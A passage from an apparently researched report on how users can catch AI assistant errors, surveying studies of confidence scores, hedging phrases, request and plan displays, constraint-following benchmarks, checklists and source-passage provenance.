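Developers have three main ways to obtain a confidence value, according to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

The first uses token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one as it writes. To score a whole word, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities of its pieces. If the three pieces of "uncertainty" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word would score the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.71. But a low score may only mean that the model could have worded the same claim differently. A participant in the preparatory study for *RELIC*, a system by Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), pointed to "footballer" and "football player", which split the probability between them.

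A developer can also have the model state its confidence, for instance as a percentage after the answer. Any chatbot can do this, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it is often too high.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one answer describes Rodrigo as a footballer for Manchester City, another as a footballer for Atlético Madrid and a third as a Costa Rican actor. The disagreement suggests that none of them is reliable. Since two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, a common measure called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

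semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to answer each question several times.

### Calibration

Confidence values are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers marked 80 percent confident, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

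Confidence values can be well calibrated and still not help users find errors. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks every answer 80 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, but the user has no reason to check one answer before another. A second assistant marks 50 answers 98 percent and gets 49 of them right, then marks the other 50 answers 62 percent and gets 31 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who checks only the answers marked 62 percent can find 19 of its 20 errors.

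Even then, the mark does not show which 19 of the 50 answers are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gives this as the reason confidence scores in an earlier experiment brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions.

### Confident errors

All three methods compare the model's output only with other output from the same model, not with outside evidence. If much of the training text credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, the model may give that claim a high probability, repeat it every time it is asked and state its confidence as 99 percent.

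Models can be confidently wrong even on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose factual questions that small open models repeatedly answered correctly. When they put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, some of the answers became wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still scored as certain. They did not test the models' own statements of confidence, which they describe as often unreliable.

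The problem was worse in models trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. About 20 percent of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20 percent of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of 0.9 or higher. A model with 27 billion parameters was no better than one with 9 billion. *HACK* (2025) reports even more certain errors in Mistral models at a lower sampling temperature, a setting that makes repeated answers more alike.

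Today's leading assistants are far larger than any of these models, so the percentages may not apply to them. But even with a larger model, comparing its answers with each other doesn't check them against outside facts.

### What users see

An interface can show confidence as a percentage, a label such as "high" or "low", or colour on individual words. (Coloured words can also be error flags from a separate checker.) The answer itself can also include hedges.

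Small changes in a hedge can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" are 16 points apart, though few writers would distinguish them. Villavicencio and colleagues cite another experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A developer who wants a hedge to mean "70 percent likely" would therefore have to test the exact words on readers.

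*RELIC* displays one of a model's answers to a question and compares each claim in it with the model's other answers to the same question. A small bar beside a keyword is blue to the extent that the other answers support it and orange to the extent that they contradict it. The bar stays empty where they don't mention the point. Clicking the bar shows the alternatives and the sentences they come from. Users can also edit a claim and see whether the new version has more support.

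This saves work that people would rarely do by hand. In the preparatory study, five people compared repeated answers in an ordinary interface, and one said they would look at only three even if ten were available. All ten participants in the main study said they would never ask a chatbot the same question several times to compare the answers.

The main task was to correct a model's biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. Two participants replaced details that varied across the model's answers with broader claims consistent with all of them. One saw that the model's confidence that Featherstone came from Leominster, Massachusetts, was fairly high, but noticed Worcester both among the alternative birthplaces and in the name of a school, and cut the claim to "born in Massachusetts". Another changed 2007 to "2000s" because the other answers gave various dates after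 2000.

However, participants interpreted the bars in different ways. Some deleted any claim that most of the other answers left out, while others kept such claims if nothing contradicted them. One accepted an unsupported phrase about "much trial and error" because it made sense. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and tested a single biography, so they could not measure whether people catch more errors with the display than without it. They also warn that a model can be consistently wrong, such as when its information is out of date. Three participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

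### What people take "confidence" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of confidence indicators in chatbots. It consists of eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence level meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone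 who reads "85 percent" as "verified" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15 percent chance of error.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. They also wanted sources, and often treated the confidence value as a cue to look at the evidence. They could forgive a correct answer marked as low confidence, but a wrong answer marked as high confidence would discourage them from using the system.

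In the survey, 79 percent of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident in an answer about health, compared with 59 percent for everyday information such as recipes. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers, while searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources ranked near the top.

Each participant in the experiment studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or what the dose of a blood-pressure drug is. The answer was either correct or plainly wrong. In the wrong answers, the plant needed water every day, the acceleration was 8 instead of 2 metres per second squared, and the starting dose was 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had a confidence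 label below the answer, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), or a set of source icons. Others combined source icons with confident or doubtful wording in the answer, or added nothing.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some expression of confidence, correct answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77 and those marked low 3.62, so the marking affected ratings as much as correctness did. Its effect was equal for right and wrong answers. The differences between kinds of indicator were small. Percentages, which the interviewees had preferred, received the least initial trust, significantly less than labels or source icons.

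Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The kind of indicator no longer affected their trust significantly, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. This is to be expected, since people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a clue. Trust still fell slightly more on average among people who had seen a high-confidence answer (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be safer for this reason.

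The experiment measured perceptions, not rates of overreliance or underreliance, because participants did not have to accept or reject an answer, look anything up or act on the information. Each participant saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the marks were reliable. The high and low marks were also unrelated to correctness, which isolated their influence but meant that they could not help anyone find an error. The experiment therefore does not show whether informative marks help people catch more errors.

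### Marking doubtful numbers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested displays of the model's confidence in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Their first experiment had no such displays and shows how much room there was for improvement. Ninety people compared pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly, without links.

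People using the model took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93 percent of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of the model's users. Both groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally, so the model's users seem not to have noticed the error.

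In the second experiment, 120 people used a model-based tool for three choices. For one group, the tool marked a measurement red if its token probability was 50 percent or less and green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. On the last choice, where the model tended to err, these were the results:

| Display | Chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
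| Red marks only | 53% |
| Red and green marks | 58% |

The marks helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Of the 19 people in the plain-text group who opened with a full comparison of the two vehicles, only two asked a useful follow-up question on either of the last two choices. In the groups with marks, 5 of 24 people who opened the same way followed up when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was likely to be wrong. Accuracy on the two easy choices was high in all three groups, so there was no sign that the marks made people reject good answers. Ratings of the experience were slightly lower with marks, though the difference may be due to chance.

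Conditions were close to ideal for the color marks to help. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements in its hidden instructions for every query except the first one of the last task. The model had to guess on that query, its guess usually appeared in red, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. A confident error would have appeared in green, and asking again would probably have produced the same error. Even with these advantages, more than four in ten people who were shown the marks chose the wrong vehicle.

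### When doubt spreads to correct answers

Highlighting performed less well when the doubtful words could be anywhere in the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with low-probability words in red or pink. Another saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, and a third had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it. Where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, the rates for the first two groups and for plain advice were:

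| Advice | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Fixed reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |

Highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points, but underreliance rose by 14, an increase that was not statistically significant. Underreliance did rise significantly in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. When the model's estimate was better than their own, 47 percent of people adopted it fully without highlighting, compared with 30 percent with highlighting. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, source links lowered overreliance without raising underreliance.

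If the figures for the logic questions are taken at face value, highlighting leads to more good decisions only when the advice is right in fewer than about 56 percent of disagreements. With a more accurate model, the correct advice people reject outweighs the errors they avoid. The fixed reminder, which gave no information about the particular answer, did better than plain advice on both measures for the logic questions, but not in the bean task. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it eventually.

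Highlighting also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. But on the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each argument in a diagram, and some every word shaded by its token probability. All could open links or search the web.

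| Display | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| One score | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the model more often, possibly because they took the unshaded words as approved. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The team deliberately kept answers with inaccurate confidence values, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

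People who saw the diagram also checked other sources less. They opened links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no confidence values, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without outside help. People had replaced some of their independent checking with the model's assessment of itself, which would be a benefit if the scores were good, but accuracy did not improve.

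The position of the marks may explain much of the difference between these results. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the measurements that the choice depended on, and the wrong measurement usually had a low probability. In the other two experiments, a word might be shaded because the fact was doubtful or just because a sound fact could be phrased in several ways, and readers could not tell which.

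### Which types of error could confidence reveal?

The evidence is strongest for factual errors, but only those the model is uncertain about. These include some fabrications as well as contradictions. A model that invents an effect of building the Eiffel Tower may invent a different one each time, and that variation would warn the user even though no source exists to refute the claim. The papers on these experiments do not report separate results for fabrications.

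Confidence values could also expose some logical errors. If a model solves 2x + 3 = 11 ten times and gets x = 4 in eight of them, the other two results are worth checking. The only direct evidence about users comes from the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where highlighting helped people resist wrong conclusions but also made them somewhat less likely to accept right ones. Participants judged the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether they found the faulty step.

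None of these experiments gave participants a document to compare with the answer, so any conclusion about context errors rests on reasoning alone. If a model summarises the passage about the Nile ten times and three of the summaries name the mountains, the inconsistency shows the reader where to check. If all ten name them, the claim looks reliable, even though a glance at the passage would refute it.

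Confidence displays are least suited to instruction errors. When the model answers the question about the capital of France instead of translating it, a 99 percent confidence score would be justified because the answer is true. Repeated sampling might reveal the error if some replies were translations and others were answers, but none of these studies tested this with users.

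## Does showing the request expose instruction errors?

A request display, which shows the system's interpretation of the task, can help users notice when that interpretation is wrong. It is much less useful when the interpretation is right but the output breaks a requirement, because the display will look correct. Models often break requirements. In a 2026 test of 14 models, even the best met every formatting requirement in fewer than half of the tasks. Designers have built displays that do much more than restate the request, but the closest user studies do not compare how many instruction errors people catch with and without a display.

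### Misreadings and broken constraints

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise last quarter's European sales. The assistant takes "last quarter" to mean the past three months, but the manager meant the last full financial quarter. If the assistant puts the dates above its summary, the manager can quickly spot the mistake. The model that failed to translate the question about France's capital also misread its instructions, and displaying the task as "answer a geography question" would have exposed the error.

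Now suppose the assistant gets the dates right but writes 130 words. The display correctly gives the limit as 100 words, so comparing the display with the request doesn't reveal the error. The manager has to check the length of the summary, and may be less inclined to do so after seeing the limit restated correctly. A request with eight constraints (such as length, format, tone or required words) needs eight such checks.

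### How often models break constraints

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which a user set one to three constraints over four to ten messages. The final answer had to meet all the constraints, and a program checked each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every constraint in 48.4 percent of the 1,245 tasks. The average was 25.1 percent. Success fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. The tasks were all possible, because the team kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

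Many of these constraints were unusual, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. A second set of 1,471 tasks had requirements closer to everyday ones, such as keeping to a persona or staying on a topic. The models met 90.6 percent of these requirements, as judged mostly by other language models. But each task had nearly seven requirements on average, so the strongest model met all of them in 76.5 percent of tasks and the weakest in 53.0 percent.

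Small failure rates add up quickly. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent of each other, then

probability of meeting all k constraints = pᵏ.

If a model meets each of eight constraints 90 percent of the time, it meets all eight only about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). To meet all eight 90 percent of the time, it would have to meet each one 98.7 percent of the time. At the original rate of 90 percent per constraint, about two thirds of the faulty answers break just one constraint and meet the other seven.

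*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured this decline with up to 12 constraints at a time. The constraints came from 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and were all checked by programs. With eight constraints, the 15 models met each one about 41 percent of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50 percent success rate at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

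Few of these failures come from misunderstanding the instruction. The models almost always complied when a set number of paragraphs was the only constraint, but their success rate across all the combinations was 40 percent, so they evidently understood the instruction but failed to follow it alongside others.

The joint rate of 5.7 percent is about 70 times what the formula predicts, since 0.41⁸ is 0.08 percent. Part of the gap arises because 41 percent is an average over very different models. At eight constraints, the individual rates ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80 percent for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5 percent, most of it from GPT-5.5.

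Failures that occur together presumably account for much of the rest. Vasileva found that most pairs of constraints failed almost independently, but that some depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that involves the sentence count. Other answers failed every constraint because the model refused the task or mixed its working into the answer. When failures coincide, they are concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers have none. If half the answers failed every constraint and the other half met each one 82 percent of the time, the individual rate would still be 41 percent, but about 10 percent of answers would meet all eight. Prompts that happened to combine easy constraints would also raise the joint rate.

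Near misses are especially hard to see. If the user asks for exactly 50 words, a 48-word answer is wrong but looks fine. In Vasileva's test, answers that were supposed to use no word twice scored an average of 79 percent with partial credit, but only 28 percent of them fully met the constraint.

How a user lays out the request also seems to matter. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to draft documents. When each constraint applied to a named section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. When the constraints applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85 on either set of tasks, even though these requests contained far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 with section-by-section constraints and 0.65 with general ones, though GPT-5 nano, a small model, did better with the general ones. The scores are weighted shares of the constraints met, so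 they look much higher than rates that count only responses meeting every constraint. A constraint on one section should also be easier to check, because a person needs to read only that section, but the experiment did not involve readers.

### Do models forget constraints in long conversations?

A list of the constraints still in force would be more useful if models lost track of them as a conversation went on. Two of the benchmarks give conflicting results on whether this happens. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that conversation length had no effect between four and ten user messages, and that models met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last.

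Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in conversations of 50 user messages, with constraints taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". An answer counted as correct if it met every constraint then in force. Accuracy fell between the first answer and the last in every setting:

| How the user set constraints | Average fall, all models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
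|---|---|---|
| One, in the first message | 26% | 12% or less |
| Three, in the first message | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

(The paper's abstract gives smaller figures than these averages.)

The simplest explanation is that ten messages are too few for the decline to show, and Xu, Chen and colleagues suggest that much longer conversations may behave differently. The tests also differed in who wrote the replies. In the shorter test, a strong model wrote the earlier replies in advance, and the model under test wrote only the final one. In the longer test, each model wrote all 50 replies, so one lapse may have led to others. Some conversations also exceeded the amount of text a model could take in, so it could no longer see the earliest messages. Those missing messages cannot explain the decline when users added and replaced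 constraints at random, because every active constraint there came from the previous 15 messages.

In the 50-message conversations, accuracy returned to about its initial level whenever the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, but it often then fell faster than it had at the start. Repeating the constraints from time to time might therefore help, perhaps with a button for this beside a running list, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test repetition.

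### Restatements, alternative readings and plans

The simplest request display is a sentence above the answer that restates the task. It takes the user a few seconds to read, but it works only if it is more specific than the request. If someone asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" and the system repeats the phrase, the user won't learn whether it applied the budget to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model also writes the restatement as ordinary text, so the answer may not match it.

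The system in Saparina and Lapata's *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) lists up to five readings of a request and gives an answer for each. For the film request, it would show one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Recognising the reading they meant is presumably easier for users than noticing a wrong assumption in a single answer. The format also avoids the extra exchange that a clarifying question would need.

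Large models did poorly when the team only instructed them to list readings, so the team trained a small model to do it. The training rewarded the model for covering every accepted answer to an ambiguous question and penalised it for giving unnecessary alternatives when the question was clear. The trained model covered all the accepted answers for 74.1 percent of ambiguous database questions and 61.0 percent of ambiguous questions about a passage in a conversation. In the remaining cases, the user's intended reading might be missing, and a list of alternatives could make the system look more thorough than it was.

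The model also offered unnecessary alternative readings. When conversational questions had only one sensible meaning, 41 percent of its answers matched the accepted answer, compared with 75 percent for clear database questions. Users who regularly have to dismiss pointless readings may stop looking at them.

Three annotators checked whether each reading matched its answer for 30 ambiguous questions from each set. They found a match in 90 percent of judgments for the conversational questions and 92 percent for the database questions. In some mismatches, the reading was correct but the query did something else, so a user could pick the right reading and still get the wrong result. Saparina and Lapata argue that stating the reading lets users quickly reject a wrong answer, but they did not test this with users.

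When a task has many steps, a system can show an editable plan before it begins. The user corrects or deletes wrong steps, adds missing ones, and then approves the plan. Correcting a misreading of the request at this stage takes far less time than redoing an hour of work. The plan cannot show whether the system will carry out each step properly.

Planning doesn't seem to make models better at meeting constraints. Vasileva compared three models told to plan before writing with the same models given the same text allowance but no such instruction. The planning instruction did not raise the number of constraints they could handle. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it, falling below 50 percent at seven constraints instead of eight. (Longer reasoning may help more. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that switching on a model's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 22.3 to 37.6 percent.) If displaying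 a plan reduces instruction errors, it will probably be because the user reads it.

People may not read the request critically enough to notice errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. It worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out, but people could also trust plans that only looked plausible. The experiment varied how much people took part in each stage, so it does not show what seeing a plan adds over seeing only the result.

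### A specification that software carries out

A model can still depart from a plan written in ordinary language. One way to prevent this is to have the model write a formal specification, which conventional software then turns into the result.

Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, applied this idea to business questions such as how profit would change if marketing spending rose. They first had three models write code for an interactive page directly from each question. Depending on the model, between 17 and 45 percent of attempts produced no working page. Errors in the working pages were harder to notice. At worst, models got the objective wrong in 77.5 percent of the questions that had one, and the constraints wrong in 58.2 percent.

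In one question, an analyst looked at weeks when a company's Division B had fewer than 15,000 "affiliate impressions", a measure of advertising, and wanted to know how much two other kinds of advertising exposure would have to increase to push sales above $950,000. GPT-5 produced a page with sliders, a chart and a card for the selected weeks. It reported that the target was out of reach and that the highest possible prediction was $933,027. But the code used the 15,000 limit only to calculate starting values, and based its predictions on all of Division B's weeks. It also tried increases that were too widely spaced to find a solution. The team's own system found increases that gave predicted sales of $1,253,612. Restating the question correctly on GPT-5's page would not have exposed either mistake.

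In the team's alternative, the model first fills in a specification with fields for the outcome, the objective, the part of the data to use, the changes to try and any limits. A program with fixed rules then builds the page from those fields. The user can compare the specification with the question before the program runs. If the field for the part of the data is correct, the program will restrict the data correctly, because its rules don't vary between questions. Checking how the system interpreted the request therefore also protects against many broken constraints. An ordinary chat answer lacks this protection because the model writes the answer itself.

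The models were not much better at filling in specifications, getting 52.42 percent of 1,215 attempts right. Most of the faulty specifications would still have produced a working page. For example, when a question asked for the five most important variables, one specification had −5 in place of 5, and the resulting page listed the least important variables in the same format. That error is easier to spot in a short list of fields than in hundreds of lines of code.

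After a person identified the type of error, the model received an explanation and examples and tried again. This raised the share of correct specifications to 80.42 percent, although some repairs introduced errors in neighbouring fields. Models could not replace the person at this stage because they judged whether a specification contained an error with 64 percent accuracy and were poor at identifying its type.

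Trained coders found the errors, and they had an agreed correct answer for every question. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users can read or repair the specifications. The coding process suggests that this may be difficult, since two coders who independently wrote down the request in each of the 405 questions initially disagreed on 44 percent of them.

### Controls that show what each preference changed

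The displays described so far show how the system interpreted the request. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system, Malleable Prompting, that instead connects each part of the request to the words it affected. A user writes a prompt such as "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs" and turns its preferences into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes an adjustable number. Clicking "funny" underlines the affected sentences, with words the preference encouraged in green and words it discouraged in red.

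To colour a word, the system compares two probabilities:

influence = probability of the word with all preferences ÷ probability with this one removed.

The preference made the word more likely if the value is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. This method covers preferences that vary by degree or can be switched off. For choices such as the audience or the number of paragraphs, a language model looks for the matching text. In a technical test, the colours correctly predicted whether moving a slider would make a word more or less likely 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for words with no colour.

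The highlights might help a user find an ignored instruction. If someone asks for a price comparison and clicking "price" highlights nothing, the answer has probably left the comparison out. But an instruction can influence an answer without being followed. A request for fewer than 100 words could have a large effect, shortening an answer from 200 words to 130, and still not be met.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 12 people who used language models every day. Each person did one writing task with the controls and another in an ordinary chat with the same model. Participants tried to reproduce three versions of a text, each with four target preferences, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Texts written with the controls met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences, compared with 3.31 in the ordinary chat.

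That result measures how closely participants reached a target, not how many errors they noticed. They may have done better because the sliders gave them finer control, because the highlights showed them what was missing, or both. The experiment did not include a version with controls but no highlights, which would have separated the two effects. Participants also had the target text in front of them, which made it easier to see what was wrong than in ordinary writing.

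### Checklists

A checklist is the best design for exposing broken constraints because it compares the answer with the request item by item. The system splits the request into constraints and attaches a test to each one. After the model answers, the system runs the tests and shows each result beside its item. A program can count words, search for a required phrase or confirm that a table has four columns. For tone, audience or relevance, the system has to use a language model or leave the judgment to the user.

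Programs can reliably test narrow requirements, but an answer can pass without giving users what they wanted. When Vasileva examined answers that had passed the test for including blocks of computer code, 82 percent contained empty blocks, with no code between the markers. A user who saw a tick beside "include two code blocks" might not check the answer any further.

Language models can judge a wider range of constraints, but they make more mistakes. Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge model on answers written to obey or break a given constraint. It missed only 0.7 percent of the violations but wrongly reported violations in 11.5 percent of the answers meant to comply. Some of those answers may really have broken the constraint, since the team inspected only a sample. If an answer met all eight items on a checklist and the judge's mistakes were independent, users would see at least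 one false alarm about 62 percent of the time. They might then reject good answers or start to ignore the marks.

Judges also disagree with one another. Xu, Chen and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, and each pair agreed on 94 to 96 percent of the requirements. But the models under test met about nine requirements in ten, so two judges would often agree by chance, and agreement beyond chance was only moderate. Such disagreement matters more to a user who relies on a single mark than to researchers who average thousands of verdicts to rank models.

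A checklist can also leave out a constraint. If the system overlooks "without naming any customers" when it splits up the request, it will not test for that constraint, and the user may see a row of ticks and assume that everything is in order. The user has to compare the list with the request before relying on the results. Showing the list before the model starts writing would let the user add missing items while doing so still takes little effort.

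### Do people catch more errors?

None of these studies tests whether showing the request, on its own, helps users detect errors. The closest evidence comes from software that turns questions into database queries. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 26 people looked for and repaired errors in such queries. The study tested three aids: a step-by-step explanation of the query with sample data, a diagram of the query, and a dialogue in which the system asked about parts it was unsure of. The aids did little to help people find and repair errors more accurately or more quickly.

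The step-by-step explanation is a form of request display, because it tells users in ordinary language what the system is about to look up. The result therefore suggests that people may not notice a misreading even when it is on the screen. However, the study was small, and a database query is harder to follow than a restated request for a summary. Users also had to repair the query, so someone could spot a misreading and still fail the task.

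A direct test would show the display to only some participants and report results for misreadings and broken constraints separately. Suppose a restatement cut overreliance from 80 to 40 percent for misreadings but raised it from 80 to 90 percent for broken constraints. If broken constraints made up four fifths of the errors, the combined rate would stay at 80 percent, and the display would appear to have no effect.

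## Does showing the retrieved passage expose context errors?

Showing users the passage behind a claim helps them catch context errors, at least when the claim is a single fact. In the most direct test, people who read three short passages judged answers faster than people who had the full article, and about as accurately. They caught an estimated 81 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 40 percent for people who read a model's explanation instead. Passages helped less with answers that combined material from several places, and they do little to reveal what an answer has left out.

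### How software ties a claim to a passage

Some systems write the answer first and then search the document for matching text. The simplest way is to compare words. BM25, a long-established search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Other systems compare meaning. They convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how closely two lists point in the same direction:

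similarity = a · b ÷ (|a| |b|).

Sentences with similar meanings score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) applies this method to summaries of patient records. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it with the most similar sentence highlighted. The system classes the pair as verified if their similarity is at least 0.70, a threshold the team chose by reviewing matches with clinicians. But a similar sentence does not necessarily support the summary. "The scan showed a tumour" and "The scan showed no tumour" share nearly every word, so they could easily pass the threshold. The interface also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary draws on several.

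A model can instead cite its sources as it writes. In *HoT* (2025), the model first repeats the user's question with tags around the key facts, then puts matching tags in its answer. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, but the model may still tag the wrong fact.

Quotations are easier to check because ordinary software can search for the exact words. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for writers that answers from 162 documents about climate storytelling. The model supplies quotations, and the software looks for each one in the documents. An exact match scores 1, a partial match scores between 0.4 and 1, and a few scattered keywords score less than 0.4. Clicking a quotation opens the document at the matching passage.

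The check scored 84 of 1,340 quotations below 0.8, and the team confirmed that 79 of those were wrong. Of the 79, 37 were invented, 36 were attributed to the wrong source and six were paraphrased. An exact match proves only that the words are in the document, so the writer still has to decide whether they support the model's claim.

### Retrieved text and supporting text

A list of the passages a RAG system retrieved shows what the model received, but the model may have ignored some of them. Its answer might depend on one sentence in those passages, or on nothing in them.

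*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) proposes a test of whether a passage is enough to produce the model's answer. The test gives the model only the passage and asks the original question again. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the passage is enough.

Retrieved passages are often not enough to reproduce the model's answer. One study tested this on five collections of documents, with 500 questions each. Given only the sentences most similar to the question, up to a tenth of the text, GPT-4o reproduced its original answer in 49 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the collection. Asking a model to name the sentences behind an answer worked about as well. On average, the sentences named were enough to reproduce the answer in 74 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 percent for GPT-4o mini and 53 percent for Gemini 2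 Flash. Newer models may do better.

When the passage doesn't account for the answer, the user has to go back to the whole document. Lin and his colleagues work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The journalists often review each file by hand to check details such as officers' names. A keyword search made this seven times faster, but it missed relevant text and returned a lot that was irrelevant.

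The team's system, BLIP, searches for a short passage from which the model gives the same answer, then trims it until removing another sentence would change that answer. This guarantees that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that the answer is right. A model that misreads a sentence in the full document will probably misread it again in the extract. The user may still notice the mistake, and has much less to read.

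Trimming can also remove the evidence of an error. Suppose a lease says that the tenant may leave with 30 days' notice, and the next sentence limits this right to the first year. If the model overlooks the limit, it will give the same answer without the second sentence, so trimming will remove that sentence. The trimmed passage will then contain only the first sentence, which appears to confirm the answer.

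### How a genuine passage can mislead

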